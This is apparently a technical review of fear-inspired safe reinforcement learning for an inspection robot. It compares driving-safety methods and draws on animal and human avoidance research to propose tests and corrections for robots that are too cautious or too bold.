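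The full method had only about one more success in 450 episodes than the ordinary policy alone, but it finished a quarter faster. Choosing between the two policies by fear instead of at random prevented about seven failures in 450 episodes here, and about 15 at a simpler intersection. The limits on the emergency policy's actions made the largest difference to safety. Removing only the braking requirement lowered success by about one percentage point, and removing the limits on steering and acceleration as well lowered it by another ten.

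Without the fear cost, the ordinary policy had more than twice as many failures. However, removing the fear cost also removed the ordinary cost estimate, so the test compares having a cost limit with having none. It does not show whether adding fear to an ordinary cost limit improves anything.

Combining predicted collisions with uncertainty also made little difference. At the intersection in the table, choosing the policy by uncertainty alone gave 97.3% success, and by predicted collisions alone 96.7%. At the simpler intersection, uncertainty alone gave 96.2%, predicted collisions alone 98.4%, and the combination 98.7%. At both intersections, the combination succeeded in about one more episode in 450 than the better single measure. It may still be safer for an engineer who doesn't know in advance which measure will work better.

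At the most difficult single intersection, Brain-SAD succeeded in 97.1% of episodes and FNI-RL in 93.5%. Over six intersections in a row, Brain-SAD succeeded in 94.0% and FNI-RL in 92.2%. But SafeAuto, which uses a language model and explicit traffic rules, reached 96.7% at the difficult intersection. Confirming a true difference of 0.4 percentage points would take about 24,000 episodes for each method. Brain-SAD also kept a smaller safety margin there than SafeAuto. Its median time to collision, the time before two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed, was 1.10 seconds, compared with 1.31 for SafeAuto.

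### Comparisons with ordinary safety methods

None of these three papers tests a carefully tuned, ordinary constrained method. The SAGE paper compares SAGE with standard agents, FNI-RL, imitation methods and a route planner. Rong and colleagues compare Brain-SAD with 14 other methods, but none is a plain cost budget with a well-chosen multiplier. Han and colleagues tested a penalty for surprise, not a limit on capture.

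Spoor and colleagues found that tuning can change an ordinary method's results a great deal, so a fear-based method with carefully chosen settings could easily beat a constrained method with poor ones. This concern also applies to Mahajan and colleagues' Pavlovian avoidance model.

Ordinary methods also have many of the same parts. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER has a rule much like SAGE's fear and takeover, but it counts the harm so far against a budget and measures uncertainty by disagreement between models. Those differences are useful for the inspection robot. In SAGE, "fear" is mostly a name for predicted harm plus uncertainty, but the falling threshold is a distinct mechanism that may be useful. Brain-SAD bases its division between planning and emergencies on the brain, but robots with a route planner and an emergency stop already have that division.

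Biology can still help an engineer think of a useful design. To test whether it improves performance, the engineer should start with an ordinary agent that has the same crash penalty, expert and amount of tuning. The next version could add uncertainty to the predicted cost, and another could also lower the threshold in unfamiliar places. If two versions had true collision rates of 13% and 10%, each would need about 1,800 test runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

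The engineer should also count collisions during training and the times the expert took over. A robot that calls for help at every doorway may never fall, but it saves its operator little work.

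## Finding and correcting too much or too little caution

An operator soon notices when a robot falls, but a robot that too often refuses to go through doorways causes no accidents to investigate. Its log shows only refusals, each consistent with the robot's estimate of danger. Experiments on animals and people show how this kind of caution can continue long after the danger has gone.

### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

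In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of an electric shock. The dogs kept jumping long after the researchers had switched off the shock. A dog that jumps in time feels no shock whether or not the current is still on, so it can't learn from jumping that the danger has gone.

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, found the same problem in people. They paired a signal with electric shocks and taught people to prevent the shock by pressing a button. They then presented the signal without shocks and let only one group use the button. When they later tested everyone without the button, the people who had been able to press it still expected a shock and still sweated more at the signal. The others had largely stopped doing both.

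Later evidence on such safety behaviour is inconsistent. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* compared actions that ruled out the threat with actions that only reduced it. In both experiments, ruling out the threat prevented people from learning that it had gone. Similarly, if a person lays a steel plate over every sill before the inspection robot crosses, safe crossings provide no evidence about the floor underneath. A slack safety tether is better, because the wheels still drop if the floor is missing.

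How long avoidance lasts also depends on how reliably it has worked. Dymond (2019), in *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders*, describes an experiment in which avoidance faded sooner if it had prevented the shock only some of the time than if it had always worked. A robot that refuses to go through a doorway never falls there, so this kind of caution could be especially persistent.

Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, describes a similar effect in an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer, who rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for it. Once the animals had stopped using that route, the researchers rewarded them for taking a new one, and the animals never went back to the old route. A robot might likewise keep avoiding a doorway after someone has repaired the sill. If the room has another entrance, the operator may not notice until that entrance is blocked.

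### Different reasons for holding back

*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) describes a task that separates how much people care about harm from how quickly they learn about it. On each of 200 trials, people chose between two pictures. One was more likely to earn a coin but could also produce a scream mixed with a high-pitched noise, which the other never did. The chances of a coin or a noise drifted over time, so people had to keep learning them. The researchers tested 369 people online and repeated the study with another 629.

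They fitted a model in which each person has a sensitivity to reward, β_r, and a sensitivity to punishment, β_p. In simplified form, a person has equal reason to choose either picture when the chance of the noise is

$$q^{*}=\frac{\beta_r}{\beta_p}\,\Delta$$

where Δ is how much more likely the riskier picture is to earn a coin. If the difference is 20 percentage points and the two sensitivities are equal, the person should switch to the safe picture when the chance of the noise exceeds 20%. If the person is twice as sensitive to punishment as to reward, this falls to 10%. The ratio β_r/β_p therefore works like the relative value of a room and a fall in the robot's threshold.

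In both samples, people who felt more anxious during the task chose the riskier picture less often and had a lower ratio of reward sensitivity to punishment sensitivity. Anxiety accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's choices. People set the volume of the noise themselves, and when Yamamori and colleagues controlled for how unpleasant they found it, anxiety still predicted avoidance, but the sensitivity ratio no longer clearly explained the link. Symptoms of clinical anxiety did not predict people's choices.

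More anxious people also seemed slower to update their estimates of the chance of a noise. But when 57 people repeated the task, their learning rates for punishment were unreliable, so this finding is weak. It is still useful to distinguish between a robot that gives too much weight to harm and one that learns too slowly. More evidence won't fix the first problem, and changing the penalty for a fall is the wrong correction for the second.

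A Pavlovian bias can also produce excess caution. Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested 58 healthy people and 43 people with mood or anxiety disorders. In some trials, people had to act to avoid losing points, but the prospect of a loss tends to make people hold still. This tendency was stronger in people with disorders, particularly when they were at risk of an electric shock. A robot with a fixed rule to stop whenever its danger signal rises could have the same fault, even if its estimates and the penalties it assigns to outcomes are correct.

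### Adjusting fear in simulated agents

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and colleagues gave an agent a fear threshold that they could change directly. The agent had to find a goal on a simulated pavement without stepping into the street. A memory network compared its last three camera images with 38 examples of approaching the street and 38 of moving safely. If the match with the dangerous examples exceeded the threshold, the agent received a penalty, so a lower threshold penalized it in more situations.

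The researchers trained each version for 1,000 episodes, with five runs per version. An episode ended when the agent stepped into the street or reached the goal, or after 150 steps.

| Fear setting | Average episode length, in steps |
|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | 108 |
| Threshold of 0.60 | 135 |
| Threshold of 0.25 | 129 |

The two lower thresholds kept the agent alive longer than the highest one. But the lowest threshold did not clearly do better than the middle one, and the highest gave shorter episodes than no fear. The agents hardly ever reached the goal. Their average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that used an optimal policy prepared in advance. An engineer adjusting such a threshold should test several values and measure progress as well as survival.

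In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2027) gave agents a choice like the one in a conflict test. They could go for a large reward at the end of a corridor lined with lava, or a reward 15% as large at the same distance along an open route. Prasad made an agent "anxious" by penalizing it at each step based on the share of the lava squares it could see.

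Agents of the same design without this penalty chose the rich goal 53% of the time. As the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.3, that figure fell from 43% to zero. This drop is expected given the rewards. If the rich goal is worth 1, three steps in full view of the lava at the highest penalty subtract more than the 0.85 an agent gains by choosing it. Prasad accepts that such avoidance follows directly from the penalty.

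After Prasad removed the penalty and trained the agents further, they chose the rich goal only 20% of the time. The published average and confidence interval match one of five runs recovering completely and the other four not recovering at all. The poor goal still gave some reward, so those four agents had little reason to try the corridor again. They were much like the timid mice that never learned a toy was harmless, although the agents' caution began with a real penalty.

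### Too little caution

Animals can also lose their caution when a danger disappears. In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, to an island without their main predators. Jolly, Webb and Phillips reported in 2018 that after only 13 generations, the island quolls no longer avoided the scent of dingoes or feral cats. Mainland quolls still avoided these scents, and so did their captive-born offspring, which had never met the predators. The island quolls therefore seem to have lost an inherited hazard prior.

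If a company sets its robots' hazard prior each year using records from modern buildings without open shafts, the prior will move towards zero, and the robots will be poorly prepared for their first old building. The engineer should keep rare hazards in the prior even when recent records contain none.

An agent may also ignore a hazard because its rewards and penalties don't reflect it. In the pavement task, stepping into the street ended the episode without any penalty. Sanchez and colleagues tested an older fear signal there, which compared single images instead of sequences and was always at least slightly active. It penalized the agent by about 0.5 per step on average, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. The agent could end these penalties by stepping into the street, and its average episode length fell to 61 steps.

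The inspection robot could learn something similar if its cost function penalized battery use and scrapes but a fall ended the run with no penalty. At 0.5 points per step, falling at the start of a 150-step run would spare the robot 75 points in penalties. The penalty for a fall has to reflect the damage and also exceed the penalties the robot avoids by ending the run.

Prasad also reversed the anxiety penalty, penalizing agents when lava was out of view. In a task where the agent had to pass through a gap in a wall of lava, the two highest penalties led to death rates of 26% and 70%. In the task with the rich and poor goals, the same penalties caused no deaths. An agent trained with a bonus for novelty reached the goal every time in the two-goal task but succeeded in only 6% of episodes in the lava gap task. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is cautious enough.

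One fault in an agent can also hide another. When Prasad made the lava-seeking agents value future rewards less, their death rate fell from at least 70% to zero. According to Prasad, reaching the lava requires several committed steps, which a short-sighted agent won't take. An engineer who corrected only the short-sightedness could make the agent much more dangerous.

Prasad says the analysis includes only agents that succeeded in at least half their episodes, but some of the reported death rates are 100%. These can't both be right, so the exact death rates are less reliable than the general pattern.

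An agent can become bolder in a new setting even if its penalties and threshold stay the same. For example, Shithil and Liu's best critic missed many unsafe runs after they changed the cables. Retraining the critic on data from the new setting is a better remedy than lowering the trigger, which would also stop more safe runs.

### Testing the robot with mild hazards

Avoidance alone doesn't show that an agent is too cautious. According to *Navigating the approach-avoidance matrix*, 242 people foraged in virtual reality in three areas with different rewards and risks of an electric shock. They favoured the safest area, which offered little reward. This could be excessive caution, or sensible for people who strongly dislike shocks. The robot's operator can more easily judge whether the robot is too cautious, because the operator sets the penalties and can calculate which doorways it should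 enter.

Usée, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a useful design in *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning*. They showed 50 people four patterns of circles hiding two or six coins, with a 10% or 80% chance of an electric shock during the search. People first had to learn each pattern's reward and risk, and identified both after every trial. In the next phase they could leave a search whenever they liked, and in the last phase the researchers told them there would be no shocks. The published results cover only the learning phase, so they don't show how people's searching changed.

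The separate learning phase is worth copying because, if the robot enters a dangerous mock doorway, the tester needs to know whether it underestimated the danger or accepted it. The robot should first make slow passes through each type of doorway, and the tester should compare its risk estimates with the true risks.

A test with a 0.2% chance of a fall would take thousands of passes, so the tester should use a milder and more frequent hazard. For example, each mock doorway could have a hinged floor panel that bumps the robot by dipping a few centimetres on a random share of passes. If entering a room without a bump scores 1 and a bump scores −4, the robot should enter when the chance of a bump is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The tester can then make one change at a time.

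| Change | Expected result | Sign of too much caution | Sign of too little caution | Setting to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary danger from 0% to 40%, with reward fixed | Enters below 20%, refuses above | Refuses at 5% | Enters at 40% | Danger estimate, then threshold |
| Raise reward from 1 to 3, with danger fixed at 30% | Enters if harm has a price; still refuses if risk has a fixed limit | Refuses despite a price | Enters despite a limit | Reward scale, or how the limit is enforced |
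| Raise the cost of a bump from 4 to 9, with danger fixed at 15% | Stops entering, as the threshold is now 10% | Was already refusing | Keeps entering | Value given to the robot and its load |
| Remove the danger | Enters again after enough safe slow passes | Never enters again | Enters after one or two passes | Hazard prior, learning rate and probes |
| Restore the danger | Stops entering after several bumps | Refuses all doorways after one bump | Keeps entering after dozens of bumps | Weight on old records |

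The robot should also approach some bright doorways with solid floors. If it avoids those too, it may be avoiding movement in general. Prasad's agents stopped moving forward when the penalty for each step was large enough, which hid any effect of the anxiety penalty.

Twenty approaches at each risk level are enough to detect a large fault. If the robot refuses all 20 doorways with a 5% risk, the tester can be 95% confident that it would refuse at least 86% of all such doorways. The test should include some risk levels at which a properly working robot would enter and some at which it would refuse. When Prasad tried the anxiety penalty in a three-dimensional simulation, even the unmodified agents always took the safe route, so the test could not show any increase in avoidance.

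The last two steps of the test depend on how the robot uses old records. Suppose it has hit a dipping panel in 12 of 40 passes and estimates the danger at 30%. Once the tester removes the danger, the estimate falls to 20% after 20 safe passes and 10% after 80. If the tester then restores the 30% danger, a robot that gives every record equal weight will typically need another 120 passes, with about 36 bumps, before its estimate exceeds 20% again. The robot should therefore give recent bumps more weight, or discard old records when there are signs that the building has changed.

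Removing the danger can also show why a robot keeps refusing. If the robot never enters again on its own, the tester should make it take the safe slow passes. If its risk estimate then falls and it starts to enter, it was avoiding the evidence it needed. If the estimate falls but it still refuses, the threshold is probably too strict. If the estimate barely changes, the prior is too strong or the robot learns too slowly.

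The tester should repeat the procedure under different lighting and on different floors, because a critic may work only in the setting where it was trained. If the agent is still training, the engineer should freeze its policy before each test, because the agent can swing between too much and too little caution as its cost multiplier oscillates. The removal and restoration steps should update only a temporary hazard record. Results from the hinged panels must also stay out of the robot's permanent training data, or the robot may learn that a missing floor causes only a bump.

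The test can detect faults in the robot's settings, but it can't show that the real threshold for falls is correct. That still depends on how bad a fall would be and on having enough evidence about small risks.

The same symptoms can have different causes, as these animal and machine failures show.

| Fault | Animals or people | Machines | First correction to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance prevents learning | Dogs kept jumping after the shocks ended | Four of five anxious agents kept avoiding the rich goal | Supervised passes |
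| Harm has too much weight | More anxious people avoided the noise more and earned fewer coins | Agents with the highest lava charge always chose the poor goal | Cost of harm or threshold |
| Harm has too little weight | Hippocampal patients rated danger normally but hid less | Maze agents with a mild capture penalty never waited | Cost of harm or threshold |
| Training omits a hazard | Island quolls ignored the scent of dingoes | Stepping into the street carried no penalty | Cost function and hazard prior |
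| An estimate doesn't suit the setting | Players hesitated as if taking tokens woke the predator | A critic missed unsafe runs after the cables changed | New data and recalibration |

### Supervised re-exposure

Prasad first tried to correct the anxious agents by rewarding them for reaching the avoided route. This failed because they never went there to collect the reward. Prasad then penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. Once the penalty was gone, the agents chose the rich goal 93% of the time, which is consistent with 14 of 15 runs recovering. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from one recovery in five.

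The corrected agents also chose the rich goal more often than agents that had never been anxious, which did so 53% of the time. Extra training may explain some of the difference, and the rich goal was the better choice in that task. But a correction that made a robot bolder than it was originally could be dangerous.

The risk is easy to calculate. If an engineer penalises the inspection robot by *r* for each refusal, it should enter whenever the chance of a fall is below

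$$\frac{b+r}{b+L}$$

Here *b* is the value of a safe room and *L* is the loss from a fall. If *b* is 1 and *L* is 500, a refusal penalty of 10 raises the threshold from 0.2% to about 2.2%. The engineer should therefore use the penalty only at doorways that a person has inspected, and remove it before the robot returns to work.

The engineer should also record this refusal penalty separately from harm. Solomon notes that punishing an avoidance response with the same stimulus that created it can strengthen the response at first. In one experiment he describes, rats that had learned to run from a shock stopped running sooner when researchers punished it with a loud horn instead of another shock. A robot's safety critic could have a similar problem if it counted refusal penalties as harm. It might learn that being near a doorway is dangerous, and the robot might start avoiding the whole corridor.

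Progress under supervision may not last. Dymond describes an experiment in which researchers stopped people from using their avoidance response while showing them that a threat had gone. When people could use the response again, their fear and avoidance returned, though avoidance did not return in a similar experiment. The robot's final test should let it refuse to go through a doorway while the supervisor is out of its sight, in case it has learned that doorways are safe only when someone is watching.

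### Scheduled low-harm probes

A robot can also check its refusals regularly by slowly passing through a random sample of the doorways it would normally refuse. The sample needs to be random because a robot that chose which doorways to test might pick the ones that looked safest, and the results would be weak evidence about the others.

Probes can take a long time to correct a strong belief. At two probes per mission, even the robot with the flexible prior would take 200 missions to make the 400 safe passes it needs.

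Probes are suitable only if a slow pass limits the harm. Even a slow pass could injure someone working below if the robot knocked a loose panel into the shaft. The operator should exclude doorways where this could happen from the schedule and send a person to inspect them.

### Relabelled costs

If the cost function omitted a hazard, the engineer can relabel old records to include its cost and retrain the critic. For example, the robot's logs might show every fall even though the original cost function counted only scrapes. The critic can then learn from those falls without the robot having to fall again. Relabelling cannot help if the logs contain no falls, in which case the engineer may need simulated falls or examples from other robots.

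Adding a cost changes what an existing budget allows. Suppose a robot averages one scrape per run, each scrape costs 1, and the budget is 1 per run. If the robot also falls once in 200 runs and the engineer adds a cost of 100 per fall, its expected cost rises to 1.5 per run. Training will then push the robot to reduce scrapes as well as falls, which may make it too cautious around furniture. A separate limit on falls avoids this.

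Relabelling can also correct excess caution. If the engineer had penalised harmless near misses, removing those penalties would make entering the corridor look better in the old records. This works best with an algorithm that learns from stored data. Prasad's agents learned only from their recent behaviour, so once they stopped using the corridor, they had no recent experience there to relabel.

### A threshold that tightens faster than it loosens

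It makes sense for the robot to become more cautious quickly after an unexpected bump and to relax slowly. The engineer should build this asymmetry into the threshold and keep the danger estimate calibrated. Suppose instead that each bump moves the estimate 20% of the way towards 1, while each safe pass moves it only 5% of the way towards 0. At doorways with a true risk of 10%, the estimate would average about 31%, and the operator could no longer use it as a probability.

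An asymmetric threshold can also make the robot permanently too cautious. Suppose its normal threshold at the mock doorways is 20%. Each bump halves the threshold, and each safe pass raises it by 5% of its current value, up to the normal level. Suppose also that one doorway type has a correctly estimated risk of 8%, so the robot should enter. After one bump the threshold is 10%, and the robot still enters. But it has a 57% chance of bumping again in the next ten passes, which would push the threshold below 8%. The robot would then stop entering these doorways and make no more safe passes to raise the threshold again.

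The engineer can prevent this by letting inspections and slow probes restore the threshold too. The threshold should never rise above its normal level, however many safe passes the robot makes. A bump should tighten the threshold only for similar doorways, unless the bump suggests a fault in the robot, such as a failing depth sensor. In that case, the robot should stop entering doorways until someone has checked the sensor.
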